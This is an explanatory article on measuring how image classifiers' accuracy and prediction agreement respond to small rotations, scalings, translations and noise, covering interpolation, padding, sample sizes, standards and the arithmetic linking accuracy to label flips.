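# Testing image classifiers with small rotations, scalings, translations and noise: accuracy and prediction agreement

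## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust to small geometric changes?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and assigns the picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "otter" or "fire engine". The classifiers discussed here are mostly neural networks, whose internal numbers are adjusted during training on many labelled examples. A photograph of an otter still shows an otter after it is rotated by five degrees, shrunk by a tenth or shifted sideways by one pixel, so one would expect the classifier to give it the same label. Sometimes the label changes, even when the alteration is too small for a person to notice.

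A classifier is robust to small geometric changes to the extent that its output stays the same when they are applied to an image. To measure this, researchers apply a perturbation, which is a controlled rotation, scaling, translation or addition of noise. In a sweep, they repeat the test at a series of strengths and record accuracy and prediction agreement at each. Accuracy is the share of images whose top-ranked label is the true label. Prediction agreement, which many papers call consistency, is the share of images whose label under perturbation matches the reference prediction, the label that the same model gives to the unaltered image. Agreement can be measured without true labels.

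### From scores to a label

For a list of $K$ classes, a classifier computes $K$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which are real numbers with no fixed range. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Each $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and together they sum to 1. The class with the highest probability is the top-ranked, or top-1, label. (The word "probability" needs some caution: nothing in the formula guarantees that a model with a top probability of 0.9 is right nine times in ten.)

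A flip is a change in the predicted label under perturbation, whether or not either label is correct. Very small changes in the scores can cause one. Suppose a model gives "otter" a score of 2.0, "beaver" 1.9 and "seal" −1.0. The probabilities of otter and beaver are then 0.51 and 0.46, so the label is otter. If a one-pixel shift raises the score of beaver to 2.1, the two probabilities become 0.46 and 0.51, and the label flips although neither has changed by more than about 0.05. Conversely, the probability of otter can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without a flip. For this reason, Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, recorded both how often the top-1 label changed and how much the probability of the originally top-ranked class changed. The probability measure lets them check whether flips happen only when the top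 classes are nearly tied.

### The datasets

Most of the experiments use one of three public datasets. MNIST holds greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels. LeCun, Cortes and Burges scaled every digit to fit a 20-by-20 box and placed its centre of mass at the centre of the frame (*THE MNIST DATABASE*). A model trained only on MNIST is therefore trained on digits in one position and at roughly one size, so translating a digit by even two or three pixels takes it outside the training data.

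CIFAR-10, created by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 of them for training. Its ten mutually exclusive classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A one-pixel shift moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 3% of its width, seven times the proportion for an image 224 pixels wide, so results for shifts measured in pixels do not carry over from one dataset to the other.

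ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs from the web, arranged by the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that "trained on ImageNet" usually refers only to the subset used in a 2012 competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the size of this subset as 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes, with one true label per image. The organisers keep the test labels hidden, so robustness tests generally use the validation images. Two features of the data matter when interpreting the results. Well over a hundred of the classes are dog breeds, and a change in prediction from one terrier to another counts the same as a change from a terrier to a teapot. The objects are also large, filling 35.8% of the image area in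 the average category. The photographs come in many sizes, but the networks typically take an input of 224 by 224 pixels, so testers have to crop or resize every picture before the test.

### One map for rotation, scaling and translation

Put the origin at the centre of the image and let $(u, v)$ be the position of a pixel. A rotation, a uniform scaling and a translation together carry that pixel to

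$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} s\cos\theta & -s\sin\theta \\ s\sin\theta & s\cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{pmatrix}$$

The angle $\theta$ sets the rotation about the centre. The factor $s$ sets the size, with values above 1 enlarging the image and values below 1 shrinking it. The offsets $\delta u$ and $\delta v$ shift the image horizontally and vertically, in pixels. With $\theta = 0$, $s = 1$ and both offsets at zero, the image is unchanged. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, omit $s$ because they study only rotations and translations. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, examined the family of "similarity" transformations, which includes all four parameters. An unrestricted 2-by-2 matrix would also allow shearing and uneven stretching.

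Software usually applies the map in reverse, computing where in the old image each pixel of the new image should get its value. That location seldom falls exactly on a pixel, so the software blends the neighbouring values. If the location lies outside the old image, the software fills in a value, such as black. Added noise leaves every pixel in place and changes its value, typically by adding a random number, so it is not part of the map.

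The distance a pixel moves under rotation or scaling depends on its distance $r$ from the centre. A rotation by $\theta$ moves a point by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$, and a scaling by $s$ moves it by $|1-s|\,r$. In a 224-pixel image, the midpoint of each edge is 112 pixels from the centre and each corner is about 158, which gives the following displacements in pixels.

| Point in the image | Distance from centre | Rotation by 5° | Scaling by 0.9 | Translation by 1 pixel |
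|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Halfway to an edge | 56 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1 |
| Midpoint of an edge | 112 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 1 |
| Corner | 158 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 1 |

A seemingly modest rotation moves the corners by about 14 pixels, and a scaling by 0.9 moves the edge midpoints by about 11. Degrees, scale factors and pixels have no common unit, so a model that withstands "5" of one and fails at "5" of another is not necessarily more vulnerable to the second.

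Pixel-by-pixel comparison is a poor measure of the size of a geometric change. It subtracts the values at matching positions, so a one-pixel shift produces a large difference wherever a dark pixel borders a light one. In an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving the pattern sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This is the largest change that the image format allows, yet a person still sees the same stripes. Fur, grass and small lettering show a weaker form of this effect. People recognise objects largely by how edges and surfaces lie relative to one another, which a shift does not change. Research on adversarial examples (inputs that somebody has altered slightly to cause an error) had mostly treated two images as similar only if their pixel difference was below a threshold. Engstrom and colleagues object that small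 rotations and translations can fail this criterion even though they look harmless to people. Fawzi and Frossard add that once a shape no longer overlaps its old position, moving or turning it further need not increase the pixel difference.

### Invariance and equivariance

A classifier $f$ is invariant to a transformation $T$ if applying $T$ to any image $x$ leaves the output unchanged, i.e. $f(T(x)) = f(x)$. It matters whether the output is the label or the probabilities, because the label can stay the same while the probabilities change. Unlimited invariance is undesirable. For example, a classifier invariant to all rotations could not tell a handwritten 6 from a 9, because a 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9. Tests therefore state a range of transformations, and "robust" in practice means approximately invariant within that range.

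A representation inside a network is equivariant if it transforms in step with the input. Suppose one layer produces a map with high values wherever the image contains something like an ear. If moving the image three pixels to the right also moves the high values three pixels to the right, the map is equivariant to that translation. Azulay and Weiss show that this leads to invariance, because when a response moves exactly with the image, its sum over all positions adds the same numbers and does not change. Many networks end by averaging over all positions, so a shift should not affect their output.

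The same authors distinguish full from partial translation invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for a pattern and a shifted copy of it, even if the pattern looks nothing like its training data. A partially invariant system does so only for patterns that resemble its training data. Testing a classifier only on shifted photographs similar to its training data cannot show which kind of invariance it has.

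### Average case and worst case

An average-case result comes from applying a fixed or randomly drawn perturbation. Azulay and Weiss's test is average-case because they applied the same kind of one-pixel change to every image, without searching for a damaging one. A worst-case test uses the most damaging perturbation in a stated range for each image, so an image counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every perturbation tried.

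A classifier's average accuracy under random transformations can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues searched a grid of 31 angles and 5 offsets in each direction, or 775 combinations per image. A model that mislabels every image at just 8 of those points, with different points for different images, would have about 99% accuracy at a randomly drawn point but zero worst-case accuracy. The average is relevant for a camera that tilts at random, while the worst case is relevant when an opponent can pick the tilt or someone wants a guarantee. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) defines a worst-case score based on the smallest transformation that causes an error, and an average-case score based on the size at which random transformations cause an error with probability one half.

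### Where the expectation came from

Early machines for reading printed characters were sensitive to where a character sat in the frame, so their designers had to standardise its position beforehand. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, proposed a neural network that would make this step unnecessary. It contains groups of cells that detect the same feature at different places, because every cell in a group has the same pattern of input connections, shifted across the image. Other cells pool these detectors by responding whenever at least one detector in a small neighbourhood does, so the feature can move a little without changing the response. After three rounds of detecting and pooling, each final cell covers the whole input.

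Fukushima simulated the network on a grid of 16 by 16 pixels with the digits 0 to 4, presenting each digit 20 times at randomly shifted positions. He reported that the final response did not depend on position "at all", nor on slight changes of shape or size. This was weak evidence, because he used only five patterns on a tiny grid, and with all ten digits the outcome depended critically on how he set the parameters. Modern convolutional networks still use the network's shared connections, sliding one small filter over the image and computing the same weighted sum at every position.

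Azulay and Weiss found that neither the position-independence built into convolutional networks nor training on random crops is enough to ensure invariance, though together they had made it seem a safe assumption. Convolutional networks also discard positions between layers, for instance by keeping every second one. This coarse sampling (the source of aliasing) breaks the exact link between a shift of the image and a shift of the response. Developers commonly train on random crops, cutting a window of random size and position from each photograph so that the network receives the same object at many positions and scales. Azulay and Weiss argue that this gives invariance only for images much like the training set.

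Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard with being the first, as far as they know, to observe that small rotations and translations can fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Earlier measurements had covered a single parameter such as rotation, a particular type of classifier, or simple artificial images. Fawzi and Frossard looked for the smallest combination of translation, rotation and scaling that changes a model's label for a given image. They compared the new label with the model's original label, not the true label. Because pixel difference is a flawed measure of a transformation's size, they used the length of a path from the original image to the transformed one, adding up the small changes in the image along it.

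On MNIST, a convolutional network and a classifier built on fixed wavelet filters had nearly the same test error, 0.7% and 0.8%, but their translation invariance scores were 1.7 and 2.1, where higher means more invariant. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network lowered the error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised the invariance score strongly. Even so, for images of average invariance or below, the transformed image that changed the three-layer network's label was hardly distinguishable from the original. Engstrom and colleagues, and then Azulay and Weiss, found the same sensitivity in much stronger networks trained on ImageNet. Their results made it harder to attribute the sensitivity to weak networks, such as the CIFAR-10 ones that misclassified more than a fifth of their test images.

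## How is such a test run, and what can spoil it?

A sweep needs only a trained model, a set of images and a short program. The image processing is the hard part, because rotating or shifting a digital image can also blur it, cut parts off or add pixels that no camera recorded. A test that doesn't account for these side effects measures them together with the effect of the movement.

### The procedure

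The steps below describe a sweep over rotation angles. Tests of scaling, translation and noise instead vary a scale factor, an offset in pixels and a noise level, respectively.

1. Fix the model and its preprocessing, i.e. the resizing, cropping and rescaling of pixel values that come before the network. Turn off anything random, so that the same image always gets the same output.
2. Take $n$ labelled images that played no part in training.
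3. Run the model on the unaltered images and store each reference prediction $f(x_i)$.
4. Choose a range and a step size, such as −30° to 30° in steps of 2°, before looking at any results.
5. At each angle $t$, transform every image to get $T_t(x_i)$, and run the model on the result.
6. Compute the accuracy $A(t)$ and the prediction agreement $G(t)$.
7. Plot both against the angle, with an interval around each point.

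$$A(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(T_t(x_i)) = y_i\right] \qquad G(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(T_t(x_i)) = f(x_i)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the true label, and the bracket is 1 if the equality holds and 0 otherwise. It is worth storing the predicted label and the probabilities for every image at every angle, because the two totals don't identify which images flipped.

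A simple check is to run the images through the rotation code with an angle of $t = 0$, which should give an agreement of exactly 100%. A figure of 99.7% means that the reference images and the transformed images are processed slightly differently before they reach the network, for example because the program saves one set as compressed files.

*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) defines consistency in the same way, but averages over randomly drawn shifts as well as over images. A figure for "five pixels" can therefore mean a shift of exactly five pixels or a random shift of up to five, the milder test, so a tester should state which was used.

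The step size matters most when the tester is looking for failures on individual images. Engstrom and colleagues searched a grid with angles 2° apart, but on ImageNet its shifts were 12 pixels apart, so it included no one-pixel shifts. They also found that the angles at which a model mislabels a given image do not form one continuous range, so a coarse grid can miss some of them. An average over thousands of images varies more smoothly, so measuring it takes fewer steps.

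It is better to test at several strengths than at one, because the gap between models can change with strength. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which alters images gradually, for instance towards a cartoon style, found that the gaps between models widened as the cartoon style grew stronger. It is also best to test each transformation separately, because robustness to one may not extend to another. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) varied rotation and also scale, with factors from 0.1 to 2.0. Its modified networks were more robust to translation than the unmodified one, but no better under scaling or rotation.

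### Interpolation and blur

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) explains that most pixels of a rotated image correspond to points between the original pixels, so the program has to estimate their values. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, which keeps the picture sharp but makes straight edges jagged. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, which gives smooth edges and some blur. Bicubic interpolation uses sixteen pixels and usually blurs less.

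The amount of blur depends on how far each pixel moves. A shift by one whole pixel copies the values unchanged, but a bilinear shift by half a pixel replaces every pixel with the average of two neighbours, so black and white stripes one pixel wide turn into uniform grey. A rotation does both in one image. When an image is turned by 1°, the pixels on the horizontal line through its centre that are 29 positions from the centre move by half a pixel and blur the most, while those 57 positions out move by a whole pixel and stay almost sharp.

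A model can cope with one kind of interpolation and fail on another. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) found that networks trained against damaging rotations produced with bilinear interpolation were still highly vulnerable when the rotations used nearest-neighbour interpolation, which was the default in PyTorch. Training on a mixture of nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic rotations improved robustness significantly. The paper also examined a method that turns every image to one standard orientation before classification. This would give exact invariance to rotation if images were continuous, but on pixel grids it did not, because of rounding and effects at the border.

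Processing can also leave traces that people do not see. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and when software rotates a decompressed photograph, the faint block pattern turns with it. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) tested networks that estimate the angle of a rotated photograph. One network's average error rose from 2.84° to 24.45° when the researchers saved the same test images again as JPEG files at quality 90. About three quarters of its estimates then lay within 2° of a multiple of 90°. It had mostly been relying on the angle of the block pattern. A classifier is less likely to learn this cue because it is not trained to predict the angle, so the result shows only that a network can use these traces. A sensible precaution is to save the reference images and the rotated images in the same way, as the last step before the model.

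Two controls help to separate blur from movement:

- **Rotate there and back.** Turn the image by $t$ and then by $-t$. The objects return to their places but the blur remains, and it is stronger than after a single rotation because the program has interpolated twice. Suppose agreement is 90% after a rotation by 5° and 98% after the round trip. Blur then accounts for at most a small part of the flips. If the round trip also gives 90%, blur alone could explain them.
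- **Compare whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts.** A whole-pixel shift involves no interpolation, so any flips it causes come from the movement or the border. If a half-pixel shift, which moves the picture less, causes more flips, blur is the likely reason.

### Borders, margins and padding

When a square image turns inside a frame of the same size, its corners leave the frame and four empty triangles appear. The program has to fill them with invented pixels. It can avoid this if it rotates a larger image and cuts the network's input from the middle. Seen from the rotated image, the input is a tilted square of side $c$, which is $c(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)$ wide from corner to corner. It contains only real pixels if

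$$c\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta) \le W$$

where $W$ is the side of the larger image. A common way to prepare ImageNet pictures is to resize them to 256 pixels and cut out the central 224. The ratio of 256 to 224 is 1.143, and $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$ reaches this value at about 8.9°. Up to that angle, the standard procedure needs no invented pixels. The table gives the image size needed for larger angles and the share of the frame that is empty if there is no margin.

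| Rotation | Image side needed for a 224-pixel input | Share of frame left empty without a margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 243 | 4.0% |
| 10° | 260 | 7.3% |
| 15° | 275 | 10.1% |
| 30° | 306 | 15.5% |
| 45° | 317 | 17.2% |

The 16 spare pixels on each side also allow a shift of up to 16 pixels or a scaling down to 0.875. Combining transformations reduces these limits. After a 5° rotation, for example, there is room for a horizontal shift of less than 7 pixels. A wider margin leaves more of the image out of the test. A 224-pixel square covers only half the area of a 317-pixel image, so objects near the edge are missing even before any transformation, and the reference predictions have to come from the same central square at zero rotation.

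If an image has no spare margin, the tester has to choose what fills the areas that a transformation leaves empty. Engstrom and colleagues filled them with black, then tested whether the failures came from losing parts of the picture. They surrounded each image with enough black to keep all of it in the frame under every transformation, and trained new models on these "black canvas" images. On ImageNet, the canvas lowered the standard model's accuracy from 75.96% to 73.60% on unrotated images, from 63.39% to 46.59% under random rotations and translations, and from 31.42% to 15.38% under the worst-case grid search. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 60.93% to 70.23% under random transformations and from 2.80% to 6.55% under the grid search.

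Since the failures persisted when nothing left the frame, lost content cannot be their main cause. The border could still have had some effect, though. Standard training includes no rotations, so the black-canvas models were trained only on images with upright black borders, while the rotated test images had tilted ones. This may partly explain why the ImageNet results got worse, although the paper reports no test of this.

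Engstrom and colleagues also tried mirror padding on CIFAR-10, filling the gaps with a reflection of the image. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Its three augmented models were trained on randomly rotated and translated images and differ only in the padding.

| Training | Random, black test padding | Random, mirrored test padding | Grid search, black test padding | Grid search, mirrored test padding |
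|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.76 | 66.42 | 8.08 | 5.37 |
| Augmented, black padding | 91.09 | 87.67 | 59.87 | 40.55 |
| Augmented, mirrored padding | 88.43 | 91.05 | 41.46 | 53.95 |
| Augmented, both at random | 90.98 | 91.28 | 56.95 | 52.60 |

Changing the padding between training and testing costs the augmented models about 3 points under random transformations and between 12 and 19 points under the grid search. What looks like robustness to rotation is thus partly familiarity with one way of filling the corners. Training on both kinds of padding removes most of the loss. (The standard model's 8.08% differs from the 2.80% in the main results of the same paper, so it is safer to compare figures only within the table.)

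Another remedy is to blacken everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, in both the reference and the rotated images. *TSS* (2020) applies this mask after every rotation and notes that the padding method then no longer matters, since the mask covers whatever the software or camera put in the corners. The mask also covers 21% of a square image. A tester who wants to keep the whole image can instead copy the black triangles from a 10° rotation onto the unrotated image. If this alone changes the label, the cause is the triangles rather than the rotation.

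Translations can be tested with crop shifts or cyclic shifts. A crop shift moves the 224-pixel window across the 256-pixel image, so one column of the real scene leaves the window and another enters. Shifman and Weiss prefer it because turning a camera slightly has the same effect. A cyclic shift moves the column that leaves one side to the opposite side. It neither adds nor removes pixels, which makes it convenient for mathematical proofs, but it creates a seam where the two edges of the scene meet, and a large shift can split an object in two.

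The choice between cyclic and crop shifts can change the result. Shifman and Weiss tested AFC, a convolutional network whose design guarantees the same output after any cyclic shift by whole pixels, so its agreement under those shifts is 100%. Under crop shifts of one pixel, agreement was 99.05%, and an opponent who could choose the direction of the shift could change the label of 2.7% of the images. Only models combined with Shifman and Weiss's own method for stabilising predictions scored higher. A crop shift both moves the picture and slightly changes its content. To measure the effect of the content change alone, a tester can leave the picture in place and replace only the outermost column.

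### Before or after the final resize

The size of a one-pixel shift depends on whether it is applied before or after the image is resized. If the shorter side of a photograph measures 1,024 pixels and preprocessing reduces it to 256, moving the original by one pixel moves the network's input by a quarter of a pixel. Order also matters for rotation, because only a rotation done before the final crop can fill the corners with real pixels from the photograph. Azulay and Weiss therefore measured one-pixel changes under four protocols.

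Shrinking an image can turn a tiny shift into a visible change in the network's input. Plain bilinear interpolation computes each new pixel from only four original pixels, however large the reduction. If a program shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, three quarters of the original pixels have no effect on the result, and moving the original by one pixel changes which ones do. Fine patterns such as fabric or fencing can then look quite different. This effect, called aliasing, occurs before the network processes the image. Anti-aliased resizing avoids most of it by averaging over the whole area that each new pixel covers. The Pillow imaging library does this when it shrinks an image, but OpenCV's ordinary bilinear mode does not. A test of a deployed system should use that system's resizing method. To examine the network alone, one can apply whole-pixel shifts after resizing.

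Preprocessing can also undo a perturbation. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They shrank each image to 0.9 of its size, once without a border and once with a black or white border that restored the original dimensions. On one benchmark, the openly available model LLaVA-1.5 changed 2% of its answers without the border and 5% with it. This is probably because LLaVA-1.5 resizes its input to 336 by 336 pixels, so without the border it received nearly the original picture, slightly blurred. A scaling test for a network with a fixed input size therefore needs either padding or a crop from a larger image.

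Rosenfeld and colleagues enlarged the canvas when they rotated images by 30°, so that nothing was cut off. The canvas grows by a factor of 1.37, so any system that resizes its input to a fixed size shrinks the objects to about 73% of their former width. The test then measures the effects of rotation and scaling together. Padding the reference image to the same canvas size would remove the difference in scale.

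### When the correct answer changes

The test assumes that a transformed picture keeps its original label, and this assumption gets weaker as the transformation gets larger. A 6 rotated by 20° is still a 6, but at 180° it becomes a 9, and somewhere in between people would disagree about which it is. Beyond that point, high prediction agreement is a fault because the correct label has changed.

Very small or very large scale factors can spoil the test by removing information from the image. Objects in an ImageNet category fill 35.8% of the image on average. A roughly square object of that size is about 134 pixels wide in a 224-by-224-pixel image. At a scale factor of 0.1 it shrinks to 13 pixels, less than the width of an MNIST digit, and at 2.0 it is wider than the frame. Low accuracy at these extremes is partly due to the lost information, which no improvement to the model could restore.

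Small objects cause problems at much smaller transformations, because a crop can remove them altogether. Shifman and Weiss tested only images in which the labelled object stays fully visible in every crop. This makes changes in prediction easier to interpret, but limits the results to such images. When a model answers questions about images, a transformation can change the correct answer even if every object stays in view. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that a rotation could affect the answer to a question about the ball "on the left", but should not affect whether there is an elephant in the room.

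There are two reasonable ways to set the range of transformation strengths. One is to show people transformed images and stop at the strength where they no longer reliably give the original label. The other is to use the range expected in the application. If a mounted camera never tilts by more than 4°, for example, only the curve up to 4° matters. Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 30° and translations to roughly 10% of the image size so that the images would still look similar to the originals.

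### How many images

For a fixed perturbation, each image either keeps its label or does not. If the observed agreement is $p$ on $n$ randomly chosen images, the usual approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 95% agreement, the margin of error is plus or minus 1.4 percentage points on 1,000 images, 0.4 on 10,000 and 0.2 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The engineering association IEEE recommends at least 10,000 unaltered images in its standard for testing the robustness of image recognition services (IEEE 3129-2023). Shifman and Weiss used a random sample of 1,000, which is enough to distinguish models that differ by several points but not by a tenth of a point.

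The formula is unreliable when agreement is close to 100%. If none of 1,000 images flips, it gives an interval of zero width, yet a true flip rate of 0.3% would produce that result about one time in twenty. The Wilson interval is a standard alternative that works better in such cases. Ten random rotations of each of 1,000 images yield 10,000 predictions, but these are not independent, because predictions for the same image tend to be right or wrong together. One solution is the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and measures how much the result varies. Each resample should draw whole images, keeping all ten predictions for each.

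When two accuracies are measured on the same images, the difference between them is less uncertain than it would be if they were measured on different images. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 images falls from 80% to 78% because the model loses 40 correct answers and gains 20. The uncertainty of the difference depends on these 60 images, which gives a drop of 2.0 points, plus or minus 1.5. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different images would give plus or minus 3.6, and the drop would look like chance.

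### Setting the noise level

Gaussian noise changes each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. How strong the noise is for a given $\sigma$ depends on the pixel scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.1$ corresponds to 25.5 grey levels out of 255. Many programs also divide the pixel values by their standard deviation across the dataset, which is about 0.225 for ImageNet on the 0-to-1 scale. If the tester adds the noise after this step, $\sigma = 0.1$ corresponds to only about 6 grey levels.

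Noise pushes some values below 0 or above 1, and the program usually clips them to the permitted range. Clipping changes the noise in dark and bright areas. On a completely black pixel, half of the random numbers have no effect and the others brighten it, so its average value rises by about $0.4\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ this is about 10 grey levels, enough to make a dark background visibly grey. The loss of contrast, as well as the grain, may then affect the model's predictions. Without clipping, the noise keeps its intended distribution, but the network receives values that no image file can contain.

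It is simplest to add noise once the image is at the size that the network receives. If the program adds noise to a larger photograph and then shrinks it by averaging each block of four pixels into one, the averaging halves the standard deviation of the noise.

The random numbers should come from a recorded seed, the starting value that lets another person generate the same sequence. Using the same noise pattern for an image at every noise level, scaled by an increasing $\sigma$, gives smoother curves because only the strength of the noise changes. Repeating the sweep with several seeds shows how much the results depend on the particular pattern. A full description includes $\sigma$ and its scale, whether the values were clipped, whether the three colour channels received separate noise, the image size when the noise was added, and the seeds.

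### What the standards require

IEEE 3129-2023 covers noise and geometric transformations among many other alterations. It recommends testing at different severities, but leaves the tester and whoever requests the test to negotiate them. Its measures are accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy under each alteration, and the share of images that the service labels correctly under every alteration tried. All three are based on correct answers, and none measures prediction agreement.

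The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) circulated for comment, distinguishes the drop in performance under altered conditions from the stability of the output. This roughly corresponds to the accuracy and agreement curves of a sweep. The draft gives random noise of increasing magnitude and image rotations as examples of stability tests, but sets no range or step size. The organisation running the test must first define the intended use and the threshold that counts as robust. It must test both single perturbations and meaningful combinations of them. ISO lists the document as a final draft at the approval stage.

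A tester can thus satisfy either document with very different sweeps. IEEE requires the report to name the image source, the steps of each test, the measures and the parameters of every alteration. It does not explicitly list interpolation or padding, although an annex mentions that software usually fills the pixels outside the picture with a constant. Both belong among the parameters, since changing only the padding moved the CIFAR-10 results above by as much as 19 points.

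## How can accuracy hold steady while predictions change?

Suppose a classifier labels 80% of 1,000 unaltered images correctly, and 78% of the same images after a small rotation. Although accuracy fell by only 2 points, the rotation may have changed the predicted labels of anywhere from 20 to 420 images. The two accuracies alone are not enough to determine how many.

### Five groups of images

Every image falls into one of five groups, depending on its predicted label before and after the perturbation. The counts in the last column are invented.

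| Group | Unaltered image | Perturbed image | Label flips? | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | right | right | no | 730 |
| Lost | right | wrong | yes | 70 |
| Gained | wrong | right | yes | 50 |
| Same error | wrong | wrong, same label | no | 90 |
| New error | wrong | wrong, different label | yes | 60 |

With $n$ images in total, the accuracy before and after the perturbation and the prediction agreement are

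$$A(0) = \frac{\text{kept} + \text{lost}}{n} \qquad A(t) = \frac{\text{kept} + \text{gained}}{n} \qquad G(t) = \frac{\text{kept} + \text{same error}}{n}$$

The kept images appear in both accuracies, so they cancel in the difference:

$$A(t) - A(0) = \frac{\text{gained} - \text{lost}}{n}$$

In the example, accuracy goes from 80% to 78% and agreement is 82%. The rotation flipped 180 labels. Of these, 70 were losses and 50 were gains, which leaves a net loss of 20. The other 60 flips went from one wrong label to another, so they had no effect on accuracy. (A two-class problem has no new errors, because there is only one wrong label for each image. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the group can be large.)

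### How far accuracy limits agreement

The two accuracies do limit agreement. The number of flips is lost + gained + new error, which is at least the difference between lost and gained. Agreement is therefore at most 1 minus the size of the accuracy change.

For the lower limit, add the two accuracies. The sum counts each kept image twice and each lost or gained image once, so it equals the kept images plus all images that were right at least once. The images that were right at least once number at most $n$, so the share of kept images is at least $A(0) + A(t) - 1$. Agreement includes all the kept images, which gives

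$$A(0) + A(t) - 1 \;\le\; G(t) \;\le\; 1 - |A(t) - A(0)|$$

For accuracies of 80% and 78%, agreement can lie anywhere from 58% to 98%. Both extremes are possible:

| Group | Lowest agreement | Worked example | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 580 | 730 | 780 |
| Lost | 220 | 70 | 20 |
| Gained | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| Same error | 0 | 90 | 200 |
| New error | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| **Agreement** | **58%** | **82%** | **98%** |

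The gap between the lowest and highest possible agreement is twice the lower of the two error rates, here 2 × 20 = 40 points. Agreement must be at least 90% for a model that is 95% accurate both times, but it can be anything from 0 to 100% for a model that is 50% accurate both times. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to stability mainly for models that make many mistakes.

### Why gains and losses cancel

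In some tests, accuracy stays level by design. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) made two randomly shifted versions of each image and checked whether the network gave them the same label. He drew both shifts in the same way, so the expected accuracy is the same for both versions, however unstable the network is. Azulay and Weiss came close to this when they cropped a random square from each photograph and then moved the square by one pixel. In such tests, the second version gains as many correct predictions as it loses on average, so steady accuracy is not evidence of stability.

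Rotation should cause more losses than gains, because the unaltered photographs are mostly upright, like the training data, and the rotated ones are not. Correct labels also usually outnumber wrong ones at the start, and any change to a correct label makes it wrong, while a wrong label can change to another wrong one. Even so, the losses and gains can nearly cancel.

The same count applies when someone alters the model rather than the image, for example by compressing it. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* and found that about as many answers to multiple-choice questions became right as became wrong. They attributed this balance to the margin, the gap in probability between the model's top two options. A small disturbance is more likely to swap those options when the margin is narrow. On the exam-style benchmark MMLU, Llama2-70b's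 average margin was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit compression method changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. When a wrong answer changed, it also became right more often than the one time in three expected by chance.

In the worked example, about 9% of the right labels and 55% of the wrong ones flip. Of the 110 wrong labels that flip, 50 become right. An image classifier probably behaves similarly under a mild perturbation, because the true class is often the runner-up when the top label is wrong. A stronger perturbation should also change labels with wide margins. Most of those are right, so more labels become wrong than become right, and accuracy starts to fall.

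### Is the 2-point fall real?

Because both accuracies come from the same images, the uncertainty of the fall depends only on the lost and gained images. The approximate 95% interval for the change is

$$\frac{\text{gained} - \text{lost}}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\text{lost} + \text{gained} - \frac{(\text{lost} - \text{gained})^2}{n}}$$

With 70 images lost and 50 gained, the change in accuracy is −2.0 ± 2.1 points, so the data are compatible with no fall. McNemar's test gives the same result with a simpler calculation. If the rotation had no overall effect on accuracy, each of the 120 images that changed between right and wrong would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The test statistic is the difference between losses and gains divided by the square root of their total, $20/\sqrt{120} = 1.83$, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

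The flips, by contrast, are far outside sampling error. The share of labels that changed is 18%, plus or minus 2.4 points.

An unstable model also makes a fall in accuracy harder to detect. All three cases below have the same 2-point fall on 1,000 images.

| Lost | Gained | Test statistic | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 2.58 | yes |
| 70 | 50 | 1.83 | no |
| 170 | 150 | 1.12 | no |

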